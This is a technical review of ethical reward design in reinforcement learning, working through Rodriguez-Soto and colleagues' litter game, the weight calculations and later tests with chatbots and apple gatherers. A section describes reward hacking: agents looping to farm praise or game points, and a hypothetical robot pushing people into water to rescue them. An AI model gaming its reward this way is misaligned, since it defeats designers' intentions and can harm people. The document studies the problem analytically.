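The arrival times explain these figures. The unethical agent pushes the litter away with its first action and reaches its goal on the fourth. The litter hits the other agent half the time, so the expected penalty is 5. The ethical agent puts the litter in the wastebasket on its fifth action and reaches its goal on the sixth. Discounted to the start, the bonus for using the wastebasket is worth 0.240 × 10 = 2.4.

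The regimented policy's individual value of 1.43 is the average of 2.27 and 0.59, and its evaluative value is half of 2.4. So half the time it reaches the goal on the fifth action without using the wastebasket, and half the time it does exactly as well as the ethical policy. The outcome must depend on the other agent's first move, since nothing else in the game is random. At these weights, the agent would take a five-action route that broke no norm if it had one, so it uses the wastebasket and earns praise only when doing so doesn't reduce its individual reward.

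The weights at which the best policy changes follow from setting the totals equal. The unethical and regimented policies tie when

$$4.67-5w_e=1.43+1.2w_e,\quad\text{so}\quad w_e=\frac{3.24}{6.2}\approx 0.52,$$

and the regimented and ethical policies tie when

$$1.43+1.2w_e=0.59+2.4w_e,\quad\text{so}\quad w_e=\frac{0.84}{1.2}=0.70.$$

Comparing the agent's two options on its fifth action gives the second figure more quickly. The agent can either step onto the goal for 20 points, or put the litter in the wastebasket and then step onto the goal. The second option is worth $10w_e-1+0.7\times 20$, or $13+10w_e$. The two are equal at a weight of 0.7, which matches the discount factor only by coincidence. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option would be worth $17+10w_e$, and the two would be equal at a weight of only 0.3, because delaying the goal reward would reduce its value less.

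At a weight of exactly 0.70, the ethical policy is no better for the agent than the regimented one, so the weight must be higher. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use 0.71. An effective bonus just over 7 is enough in this game, so the hand-picked bonus of 10 from 2020 would also have worked.

In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the right agent a fixed behaviour with no random first move, and the unethical agent's normative value is −10. The regimented agent now always reaches its goal on the fifth action and earns no praise, so its values are 2.27, 0 and 0. The unethical policy stops being the best at a lower weight, 0.24, because the expected penalty is twice as large. The ethical policy still becomes the best at 0.70, since the choice between going straight to the goal and using the wastebasket hasn't changed.

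This version also shows what separate weights for duty and praise would do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the two weights can always be equal, which reduces the search to one number. In this game they needn't be. If the evaluative weight is 0.71, the ethical policy beats the unethical one as long as

$$0.59+0.71\times 2.4>4.67-10w_N,$$

which requires a normative weight of only about 0.24. With an evaluative weight above 1.7, the ethical policy would beat the other two even if hitting someone carried no penalty. The game therefore has the same limitation as the two-agent version: a large enough bonus can do the work of the penalty.

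### Finding the smallest weight

Comparing the ethical-optimal policy with every unethical one would take too long in all but the smallest environments, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm in the workshop paper therefore first computes the part of the convex hull for weights of the form $(1,w_e)$, using an adapted version of Convex Hull Value Iteration, a 2008 method. This leaves only policies that are optimal for some positive ethical weight. The algorithm then selects the policy with the highest ethical value, which must be ethical-optimal, and the one with the second-highest. The smallest sufficient weight is where the totals of these two policies tie, because raising the weight favours policies with higher ethical values, so the second-highest is the last to be overtaken. In the game, these two are the ethical and regimented policies,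 so the final calculation doesn't involve the unethical policy. Computing the hull takes most of the running time, on the order of $n\log n$ times as long as solving an ordinary MDP, where $n$ is the number of policies in the hull.

Any larger weight would lead to the same optimal policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest to interfere as little as possible with the agent's original environment. But this leaves a narrow margin. At a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy totals 2.29 and the regimented policy 2.28, so an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily settle on the wrong one. A designer who cares more about reliable learning than minimal interference should choose a higher weight.

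### The change of scale in 2022

Under the smaller scale of the 2022 definition, both the penalty and the bonus in the game shrink from 10 to 1. The individual values stay the same, but the ethical values are a tenth as large:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value, 2021 | Ethical value, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

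The weights have to be ten times as large to compensate, so the changes now come at 5.2 and 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 7.1. It still depends on scale, but the designer can correct for this by calculating the weight.

The 2022 paper's description of the learning experiment still has a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical value of 2.4, both from the old scale. With a penalty and a bonus of 1, that weight would be far too low, because the unethical policy would have a total of 4.32 and the ethical policy only 0.76. The weight and ethical value match the 2021 experiment exactly, so this looks like a mistake in the write-up and doesn't affect the theorem.

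### What the agent learned

In that experiment, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the left agent with Q-learning for 5,000 rounds, using a weight of 0.71 and rewards on the 2021 scale. The agent usually took the action that looked best and sometimes tried another at random. It learned to take the litter to the wastebasket on its way to the goal. In fewer than 1,500 rounds, its values settled at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for ethics, matching those calculated for the ethical policy.

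The guarantee covers only the agent's final policy. While learning, the agent can break norms, and it must sometimes throw litter at someone to learn from the penalty not to do so. That is harmless in a simulation but would be a problem for a robot that learns on a real street.

The guarantee also assumes that the learning method finds an optimal policy, which this experiment's settings don't ensure. Each correction to the agent's table closed 80% of the gap between the old entry and the new estimate. According to the 2022 paper, the size of the corrections hardly matters because the environment is deterministic, but the other agent's first move is random. At a weight of 0.71, throwing the litter away at once has a true value of 1.12, well below the ethical policy's 2.29. If the agent tries it and happens not to hit anyone, the action appears to be worth 4.67, and a single correction raises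 the table entry from 1.12 to 3.96. Throwing litter would then look like the best choice until the agent next hit someone. The reported run still settled on the ethical policy, but to ensure this result, the agent would have to make smaller corrections as it gains experience.

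## What the definition demands when duty and praise conflict

The value of the guarantee depends on the definition it enforces. In the litter game, that definition puts the regimented agent, which never throws litter at anyone, in the same class as an agent that does, because the regimented policy earns 1.2 in praise when 2.4 was possible.

### Compulsory praise

To count as ethical, the regimented agent has to let its individual value fall from 1.43 to 0.59, a loss of 59%. The average delay is only half a step, but the loss is large because the discount factor is low, at 0.7. In another environment the delay could be much longer, and the agent would still have to accept it for even the slightest praise.

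Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, ran into this problem with a simulated delivery robot that can push people off a bridge and pull people out of the river. The normative reward penalized pushing, and the evaluative reward favored rescues. In one version, a person in the water can't get out alone but is in no danger of drowning. The robot can take the shortest path to this person, or a slightly longer one that lets it deliver its package on the way. Dargasz thinks the detour is probably permissible, and it would make the robot much better at its job. The trained robot took the shortest path, because a later rescue has a lower discounted value and the definition allows no loss of that value.

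Dargasz regards rescuing people as a duty, although the robot is rewarded for it as a praiseworthy act. This mismatch made no difference to the robot's priorities. The definition requires an ethical policy to earn the highest possible praise, so missing any of that praise disqualifies a policy just as breaching a norm does.

In their 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow Heyd in saying that the evaluative side of ethics concerns higher ideals, which can be "commended and recommended but not strictly required". Yet their definition of ethical behaviour requires an agent to pursue those ideals as far as it can, which fits badly with the philosophy behind their model.

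The theorem also holds for a looser definition, although the footnote mentioned earlier defends the strict one as necessary for the guarantee. Suppose the designer sets every evaluation to zero. The highest attainable evaluative value is then zero, every policy reaches it, and "ethical" means "breaks no norm". The proof still works, so a large enough weight still ensures that the agent learns to keep the norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses a model of this kind, with penalties and no praise. Guaranteeing that nobody gets hit therefore doesn't require the strict definition, which is needed only to guarantee that the litter also ends up in the wastebasket.

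The comparison with game theory doesn't help much either. Game theorists predict what players will do by assuming that they maximise their utility. In the litter game, the corresponding assumption is that the agent maximises its total reward. The definition of an ethical policy instead sets a standard, and a standard can be too high even if the theorems about it are true.

### Accepting any policy that keeps the norms

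The simplest looser definition accepts every policy with

$$V_N^{\pi}=0,$$

whatever praise it earns, and lets the agent choose the one with the highest individual value. In the litter game, this is the regimented policy. The definition amounts to a constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping some cost within a limit. Here the cost is the total penalty and the limit is zero. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constrained MDPs can't express an ordering of objectives like theirs, but a duty-only definition doesn't need one. Praise could still rank the acceptable policies, much as moral value ranks the acceptable worlds in McNamara's logic.

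A designer who wants the regimented policy can also get it from the weighted sum, by choosing an ethical weight between 0.52 and 0.70. At a weight of 0.6, for example, the regimented policy has a total of 2.15, compared with 2.03 for the ethical policy and 1.67 for the unethical one. This range disappears if the bonus for using the wastebasket, currently 10, is raised above about 14.6. With a bonus of 30, the agent would switch directly from the unethical to the ethical policy at a weight of about 0.33, and the regimented policy would never be the best.

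Separate weights for penalties and praise avoid this difficulty. With the original bonus, a normative weight above 0.65 makes the regimented policy better than the unethical one even if the evaluative weight is zero. The designer can then choose any evaluative weight below 0.70 without making the wastebasket compulsory. An agent with these weights does a good deed if it interferes little enough with its task, and otherwise continues the task.

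We can arguably demand more from a machine than from a person, because most accounts of supererogation depend on some sacrifice or right of the agent, and a litter-pushing robot has no comparable claim to its time. But the robot's individual reward represents somebody's interests, such as those of a customer waiting for a parcel. If the robot must earn all the praise it can, the customer waits longer, and may well be entitled to refuse the delay.

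The looser definition also relies more heavily on the list of norms. Dargasz's robot would be free to let people drown, because the only norm in its reward is the prohibition on pushing. The designer would have to make rescue an explicit obligation. Deciding which acts are obligatory can be difficult, because that may depend on the agent's other options. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a traffic dilemma with two options, in which the better one on utilitarian grounds is required. Adding a third option, which may do more harm overall but is less severe for the passenger, makes the utilitarian choice supererogatory instead. A designer who wrote the obligation for two options would ask too much when the third was available.

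Between duty alone and maximum praise lies a definition with a minimum amount of praise:

$$V_N^{\pi}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_E^{\pi}\ge\tau.$$

Every policy that keeps the norms is acceptable if the threshold $\tau$ is zero, while setting $\tau$ to the highest attainable value restores the strict definition. In the litter game, the regimented policy passes at any threshold up to 1.2. Dargasz suggests a similar threshold for fulfilling a duty "well enough", which would allow the detour to the delivery point. The idea comes from research on satisficing in human decisions. Dargasz also warns that choosing the threshold is a moral decision that shouldn't fall to the programmer, and that any explanation of the robot's behaviour has to include the threshold. Otherwise people might think the robot had neglected a duty when it had only fulfilled it more slowly.

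### A theft that pays for itself

In the litter game, the agent can earn all the available praise without breaking a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't work through a case in which it can't, but a small hypothetical one shows what the definition would require.

An agent without money is standing next to a bakery and two hungry people. It can do nothing, or it can steal some bread and then feed the two people, one after the other. Theft carries a penalty of 1, and feeding a person earns a bonus of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's choice doesn't affect its individual reward. The ethical value of stealing the bread and feeding both people is

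$$-1+0.9\times 1+0.81\times 1=0.71,$$

while doing nothing has a value of 0.

| Policy | Normative value | Evaluative value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steal bread and feed both | −1 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

Doing nothing is best for the norm and stealing is best for praise, so no policy is best for both. The existence condition therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that learns from the combined reward will steal at any positive ethical weight, and raising the weight makes stealing more attractive.

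The designer has divided the ethical reward exactly as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prescribe, yet the agent still breaks a norm to perform a praiseworthy act, which they expected the division to prevent. The designer can see this trade in the separate values, but the agent learns only from their sum.

Some readers may think the agent should steal the bread. A designer who agrees could write an exception for emergencies into the norm. Adding the two rewards together would instead make the decision depend on their sizes. With only one hungry person, the theft would total −0.1, and the agent would not steal.

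The existence condition can fail even when there is an honest way to help. Suppose the agent could earn the money for the bread with one action, buy the bread with the next, and then feed both people. It would start feeding them one step later than the thief, so the evaluative value would be 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. The definition doesn't count this policy as ethical, though most people would, because the thief scores 1.71. No other policy qualifies either. Ranking policies by the sum is more sensible here, since working scores 1.54 and stealing 0.71. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the same failure can occur wherever breaking a norm saves time on the way to a good deed.

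If the agent can buy the bread as quickly as it can steal it, the condition holds, but the agent's choice depends on the weight. Suppose the agent has enough money and buying the bread reduces its individual value by 3. Buying is the ethical policy, with a total of $-3+1.71w_e$, while stealing has a total of $0.71w_e$. The agent will buy only if the weight is above 3, and will steal at any lower positive weight. Without an ethical reward it would have had no reason to buy or steal the bread, so setting the weight too low can lead to worse behavior than having no ethical reward.

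### A larger penalty, or norms first

Raising the penalty can prevent the theft. In the original example, any penalty above 1.71 makes doing nothing better than stealing. The necessary penalty depends on how much good the agent can do afterwards. If one theft allowed it to feed a person at every later step forever, the praise would add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the penalty would have to exceed 9.

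The order of events matters too. Suppose the agent gets the bread on credit, feeds the two people with its first two actions, and breaks its promise to pay with its eleventh. The praise is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but discounting reduces the penalty to 35% because it comes ten steps later, so the designer would have to set the penalty above 5.4 to outweigh the praise. In a finite environment where at least one policy breaks no norm, some penalty is always large enough, for the same reason that some ethical weight is always large enough. To find that penalty, the designer must know how much the agent could gain by breaking a norm.

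The 2022 version of the model fixes every penalty at 1, so the designer would have to lower the praise. If feeding a person earned 0.5 instead of 1, the theft would total −0.15.

These adjustments change what the agent does without changing the definition's verdict. An agent that leaves the bread alone still isn't ethical, because it could have earned more praise by stealing. The alternative is to change the definition so that norms come strictly before praise:

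1. Keep only the policies with the highest normative value.
2. Of these, keep only the policies with the highest evaluative value.
3. Of these, choose one with the highest individual value.

In a finite MDP, at least one policy always passes all three steps, so this definition needs no existence condition. If an ethical policy exists under the original definition, the two definitions agree. Such a policy passes the first step, and no policy in the whole environment earns more praise, so only policies that earn as much can pass the second. Ranking norms first therefore changes nothing in the litter game. For the penniless agent, the original definition gives no answer, but under this one the agent does nothing, or works for the money if it can.

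An agent can learn such a ranking without weights. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* compares a weighted sum with thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which finds the actions that do well enough on the higher-ranked objective and then uses the next objective to choose among them. In a Pac-Man test with penalties for breaking norms, both methods led to the same optimal policy, whatever the size of the punishment. The test ranked norms above game points and didn't include praise, but the lexicographic method could rank praise between them.

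Ranking norms above praise also has a drawback, because the smallest breach outweighs any amount of praise. If a norm forbids walking on the grass and rescuing people counts only as praiseworthy, the agent won't cross a lawn to save someone from drowning. It would also refuse if crossing broke no norm but slightly raised the risk of a later breach. A designer could classify rescue as a duty, but then the two norms conflict and the agent's choice depends on their penalties.

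### Praise on demand

Breaking a norm isn't the only way to collect extra praise. An agent may also be able to create its own opportunities for good deeds. Suppose that it can put a piece of litter in a wastebasket, take it out again and put it back, and that each use of the wastebasket earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that repeats this forever earns

$$1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.81}\approx 5.26,$$

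while an agent that leaves the litter in the wastebasket earns 1. The agents in the litter game don't do this.

If taking the litter out is blameworthy but not forbidden, its reward is zero. The endless loop then breaks no norm and earns the most praise, so it is the ethical policy even though norms are ranked first. The existence condition holds, so the theorem guarantees that an agent with a large enough ethical weight will learn the loop.

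The agent would also abandon its task. Suppose it could reach its goal immediately after using the wastebasket, with the usual rewards of 20 for the goal and −1 for every other step. Going to the goal would then have an individual value of 20, and staying in the loop would have an individual value of −10. The future praise from staying in the loop is worth 4.74, so at an ethical weight above 6.3, the agent never goes to its goal.

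If a norm prohibits taking the litter out, with a penalty of 1, the loop has a normative value of −4.74 and a total value of 0.53. Using the wastebasket once has a total value of 1, so the agent has no reason to continue the loop. But the loop still has the highest evaluative value, while using the wastebasket once has the highest normative value. Since no policy maximizes both, no ethical policy exists, even though the agent behaves well. Ranking norms first gives the right verdict in this case.

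Much of the problem comes from replacing negative evaluations with zero. If the evaluative reward for taking the litter out were −1 instead, the loop would have an evaluative value of 0.53, less than the 1 for using the wastebasket once. The loop would then no longer be ethical, even with no new prohibition. In general, taking the litter out and putting it back increases the evaluative value only if the blame is less than 0.9 times the praise. To avoid punishing forbidden acts twice, the designer could keep negative evaluations only for acts that no norm prohibits.

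### Evidence that agents exploit such rewards

The litter loop is a hypothetical example of a familiar problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make messes on purpose. They use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a precise test for a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The robot's reward can be hacked exactly when one set of rooms scores higher than another on that reward but lower on the designer's true reward. The litter loop meets a similar condition, since it earns more praise than using the wastebasket once but leaves the street less clean.

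Agents have learned loops of this kind in computer games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Mikayel Samvelyan's account of agents trained to fight in StarCraft II. The agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields, some of which recovered over time. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% higher on average than human players without needing to finish the race. The same bonus would have been harmless if the targets hadn't come back. Dharna and colleagues conclude that one has to examine the whole environment along with the reward.

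These agents were collecting game points. The closest evidence about good deeds is Dargasz's prediction that a reward for each rescue would probably teach a robot to push people into the water so that it could rescue them. Dargasz didn't train such a robot. In the thesis, the part of the system responsible for rescues earns a reward only when the last person leaves the water. Its training run also ends at that point. Otherwise, it could push someone in and earn the reward again.

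Dargasz observed a milder effect in the robot trained with Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. A person walking along the shore would fall into the water at a particular spot, and instead of delivering its package, the robot went there and waited for the fall. This made the rescue quicker, and being ready to help is not a fault in itself. But the robot would have had no reason to warn the person even if it could, because it would have earned nothing for the warning and lost the reward for the rescue. Similarly, an agent that put up a fence might prevent every future accident and still not earn the most praise. To avoid this, the designer would have to reward prevention at least as much as all the rescues it makes unnecessary.

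Amodei and colleagues suggest limiting the reward as a partial remedy, and note that the limit may have to apply to the total rather than to each step. A limit per step wouldn't stop the litter loop, because each use of the wastebasket earns only 1. Giving the bonus only once for each piece of litter would stop it, provided that the state records which pieces have earned one. The agent could still tear up a newspaper to make new litter. A limit on the total reward for praiseworthy acts would remove that incentive too, but after reaching the limit the agent would have no reason to do more good deeds.

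The table below compares four standards, leaving the individual reward aside. "Best on both" is the strict definition, "highest sum" is what an agent learns from the ethical reward alone, and "norms first" and "duty only" are the alternatives described above. The permitted litter loop meets the "duty only" standard, but an agent following that standard has no reason to choose the loop, because it gets no reward for praiseworthy acts and the loop keeps it from its task.

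| Policy | Normative value | Evaluative value | Best on both | Highest sum | Norms first | Duty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Litter game** | | | | | | |
| Unethical | −5 | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Regimented | 0 | 1.2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ethical | 0 | 2.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Bread, no money** | | | | | | |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steal and feed both | −1 | 1.71 | No | Yes | No | No |
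| **Taking litter out is permitted** | | | | | | |
| Use the wastebasket once | 0 | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat forever | 0 | 5.26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Taking litter out is forbidden** | | | | | | |
| Use the wastebasket once | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat forever | −4.74 | 5.26 | No | No | No | No |

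## 2022 to 2026: tests beyond the litter game, and several values in order

The group that invented the litter game has since tested ethical rewards on a chatbot and on a population of apple gatherers, and has extended its method to agents with several moral values. What counts as praiseworthy differs between these later tests, and some combine the rewards for duty and praise into one.

### A survey agent that should be respectful

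Game designers usually question players after a game, when they may have forgotten details or lose patience with a long questionnaire. In *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-game Surveys* (2022), which forms a chapter of Rodríguez Soto's thesis, Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues trained a chatbot to ask questions during the game. Because interruptions can spoil a game, they wanted the chatbot to learn the moral value of respect.

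The game is a version of Pong with three levels and menus between them. The agent has 12 questions, and at each step it can ask one or wait. A rating counts as a valid answer. The player can also skip the question, which removes it from the list, reply that it is too early to say, or ignore it and play on. The agent treats players as engaged while they are moving the paddle. The table shows the rewards, with the total at the ethical weight of 0.5 that Roselló-Marín and colleagues used.

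| Player | What happens | Individual | Normative | Evaluative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Agent waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engaged | Agent asks, valid answer | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engaged | Agent asks, no valid answer | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Not engaged | Agent waits | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Not engaged | Agent asks, quick valid answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Not engaged | Agent asks, slow valid answer | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
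| Not engaged | Agent asks, no valid answer | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

When the player is not engaged, the agent has a duty to ask, because it is penalized for waiting. It earns praise only when it does this duty and gets a quick, valid answer, so none of its praiseworthy acts are optional.

This fits Rodríguez Soto's reply in the thesis to an objection about the strict definition of an ethical policy. The objection is that a policy that earns 95% of the available ethical reward should also count as ethical. Rodríguez Soto answers that the designer should leave any optional acts out of the moral value, although a more relaxed definition would be worth studying. The reply makes the strict definition easier to defend, since an agent that misses some praise has then failed to do something it had to do. But it also removes supererogatory acts from the model, and those acts were the reason for having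 an evaluative reward.

Whether the agent breaks a norm can also depend on the player's answer, which the agent doesn't control. Roselló-Marín and colleagues trained the agent with a simulated player, because learning takes many games and human players are expensive. In the starting menu, this player skips 60% of questions and says it is too early to answer the rest, so the agent incurs a penalty there whether it asks or waits. Roselló-Marín and colleagues describe an ethical policy as one that abides by all the norms, but no policy in this game does. Their algorithm selects the policy with the highest ethical total. The trained agent's accumulated reward stayed negative, which they attribute to the penalty for waiting during slow moments of play.

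After 1,000 games, the agent asked most of its questions in menus. It asked far fewer during play than an agent trained only on the individual reward, and it got valid answers to a larger share of its questions, so being respectful did not reduce the information it gathered.

The simulated player's habits help explain this result. During play, it ignores 10% of questions, skips 30% of those it doesn't ignore, and says "too early" to a share of the rest that starts from 40% and halves with each level. In later menus, it ignores none, skips 5%, and the "too early" share starts from 30%. If the halving begins on the first level, a question there has a 50% chance of a valid answer during play and 81% in a menu. An agent that aims for valid answers therefore has a reason to wait for a menu even without any ethics.

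The agent without an ethical reward didn't wait, probably because of discounting. At a discount factor of 0.7, an 81% chance of an answer two steps later is worth 0.40 now, less than a 50% chance of an answer at once. The penalty for interrupting offset this effect. With real players, waiting out of respect might have a greater downside, for example if they gave better answers while the game was fresh in their minds.

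### Giving apples away

In the survey test, good manners coincided with good results. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) instead studied a value that requires some agents to give things up for others. They focused on cases where a few agents can achieve a shared ethical aim for everyone, as when one passer-by rescues a person from a pond.

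Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a gathering game in which several agents collect apples, and each needs a certain number to survive. Some agents are much better at collecting than others. The researchers added a donation box, from which any agent can take apples, and chose beneficence as the moral value. Each agent learned separately with Q-learning. The agents learned when to donate and when to take, which made up for their unequal abilities and ensured their survival.

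Two papers from 2025 use larger versions of the game, with these rewards:

| Event | Individual | Ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting an apple from the ground | 1 | 0 |
| Spending a step with too few apples to survive | −1 | 0 |
| Taking an apple from the box when in need | 1 | 0 |
| Taking an apple from the box despite having enough | 1 | −1 (normative) |
| Donating an apple while having more than enough | −1 | 0.7 (evaluative) |

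This test separates duty from praise better than the litter game does. An agent that keeps all its apples and never touches the box breaks no norm, even if its neighbours starve. Raising the penalty for taking apples would give it no reason to donate. A donation also costs the donor a point of individual reward, so a single donation pays for itself only if

$$0.7\,w_e>1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad w_e>1.43.$$

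As with the forbidden litter loop, an agent that keeps taking an apple out of the box and donating it again gets an ethical total of −0.3 each time, but earns more praise than an agent that donates it once. Under the strict definition, the game would therefore almost certainly have no ethical policy.

The 2025 papers avoid this problem by defining ethical behaviour in terms of the ethical total. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau and colleagues) still lists the normative and evaluative rewards separately, but adds them before defining which behaviour is ethical. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) uses a single ethical reward from the start, negative for bad acts and positive for good ones.

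### Larger games, without the guarantee

The 2023 game had two agents on a 3-by-4 grid. The exact method can't handle a much larger game because Q-learning's tables become too large. In *Automated Ethical Design*, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues put five agents on a 16-by-32 grid, let each see only the area around it, and replaced the tables with neural networks. Two agents were efficient, and three often failed to pick up the apples they reached.

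Without tables, they couldn't compute the convex hull and read off the smallest sufficient weight. They estimated it from training runs instead:

1. Train the agents with a very large ethical weight, here 10, and treat the result as the ethical reference.
2. Train them again with a weight of 0.
3. For each agent, find the weight at which these two policies would earn the same total, take the highest of these weights and add a small margin.
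4. Train the agents with that weight. If they behave as ethically as the reference, stop. Otherwise, compare the new policy with the reference in the same way and try a higher weight.

One of the efficient agents had an individual value of −164.65 and an ethical value of 15.33 under the reference policy. With no ethical reward, its values were −125.33 and −0.28. The totals are equal when

$$-164.65+15.33\,w_e=-125.33-0.28\,w_e,\quad\text{so}\quad w_e\approx 2.52.$$

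For the other efficient agent, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried 2.6, which worked the first time. The table gives averages for each agent, calculated from their results.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which all five agents survive | 0% | 100% |
| Individual value, efficient agents | −109 | −131 |
| Individual value, inefficient agents | −499 | −293 |

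A game lasts 500 steps, so a value of −499 means an agent spent almost the whole game short of apples. With the ethical reward, each efficient agent lost about 22 points and each inefficient agent gained about 206. In the litter game, by contrast, the agents did slightly worse at their own tasks when both were civil. In 1,000 test games of the apple game, the agents took no apples they didn't need. The donation box was full at the end of 95% of these games, so the agents went on giving after everyone had enough. Agents earn reward for donating to the box, whether or not anyone uses the apples.

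In *An approximate embedding*, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues changed how they find both the reference and the weight. They built a learning method that puts the ethical total strictly first and the individual reward second, so the reference no longer depends on a guess at a very large weight. To find the weight, they repeatedly halved the range from 0 to 10 by testing its midpoint. For a population with two efficient agents, weights of 5 and 2.5 were sufficient, but 1.25, 1.88, 2.19 and 2.34 were not, so they settled on 2.5. These six training runs averaged about 70 million steps each. The game has more than $10^{64}$ possible states, too many to store in a table.

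| | Two of five agents efficient | Four of five agents efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All survive, no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| All survive, with ethical reward | 100% | 98% |
| Ethical value per efficient agent | 17.9 | 7.3 |

Each efficient agent earned less praise when there were four, because more donors shared the work and only one agent needed help. With four efficient agents, everyone survived in two thirds of games without any ethical reward, so help often wasn't necessary, although Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that inefficient agents can't survive in either population without help from efficient ones.

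They counted a weight as sufficient if the agents' combined ethical value was within 4 points of the reference. For the population with two efficient agents, the reference value was about 40, so a policy could pass with 90% of the ethical reward. This is more lenient than Rodríguez Soto's answer about the policy with 95%. The test also doesn't distinguish between duty and praise. Ignoring discounting, a shortfall of 4 points could mean that the agents made about six donations too few or that they took four apples they didn't need. The agents in this experiment seem to have respected the norm, since they took apples from the box only when they were short, but the test didn't require this.

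The neediest agent could also do badly even when the ethical value was high. With four efficient agents, the policies learned at the chosen weight had a combined ethical value of 29.3, slightly more than the reference's 29.1. Yet the individual value of the one inefficient agent was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference. Looking at both populations, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that the efficient agents had learned to gather more apples in the same time, which left fewer for the others. The ethical reward counts the apples agents give away but not those they leave on the ground.

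Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that their larger games come with no theoretical guarantee of ethical behaviour. The embedding theorem helps only if the agent finds an optimal policy, and Rodríguez Soto had pointed out that no method based on deep neural networks is certain to find one. This affects both the calculation of the weight and what the agents learn afterwards. A designer instead has test results for particular agents in a particular game, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had for Pac-Man, and a more systematic way to search for the weight.

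### Several values in strict order

Civility, respect and beneficence were each tested separately, but most real decisions involve more than one value. In 2023, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extended the embedding to a value system, which they define as a set of moral values ranked from most to least important. They count the agent's own task as one of these values and call it achievement. It can have any rank except first, because they hold that the end doesn't justify the means.

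An ethical policy is now one that does best under the ranking, in which each lower value only breaks ties. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and four actions. They don't name the values, but suppose that safety comes first, comfort second and achievement third:

| Action | Safety | Comfort | Achievement | Sum with weights 100, 10, 1 | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
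| A | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 15 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 10 |

B and C are equally safe, and both are safer than the other two actions. C is more comfortable than B, so C is the ethical choice. The weights 100, 10 and 1 put all four actions in the right order. But C would also rank first with equal weights, so the example doesn't show how demanding a strict ranking is.

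Suppose there is a fifth action, E, with 7.9 for safety, 4 for comfort and 30 for achievement. Under the strict ranking, C still comes first, because its safety score is 8. With the weights 100, 10 and 1, however, E scores 860 and beats C. To prevent this, the designer needs a safety weight above 270, so that a tenth of a point of safety outweighs 27 points of achievement. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes how, in strict rankings generally, the slightest gain on the first objective outweighs a large gain on the second. It suggests using such a ranking for a critical safety requirement. Strict ranking is harder to accept for a value such as comfort, where a barely noticeable improvement would justify any delay.

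Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any ranking if the numbers of states and actions are finite. They build the weights from the bottom of the ranking. First they find a weight for comfort large enough to outweigh achievement. Then they treat the weighted sum of the two as a single objective and find a safety weight that outweighs it. Unlike the theorem for a single value, this one doesn't depend on the existence condition.

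Their test is a small simulated car that drives through streets where two pedestrians choose their way partly at random. It earns 14 points of achievement for reaching its destination and loses 1 at every other step. Driving over a bumpy area costs 10 points of comfort, and hitting a pedestrian costs 10 points of safety. As in the method for a single value, the algorithm computes the relevant part of the convex hull and then the smallest sufficient weights. The hull contained 14 policies in this case, including these two:

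| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for achievement alone | −7.5 | −20 | 10 |
| Ethical | 0 | 0 | 6 |

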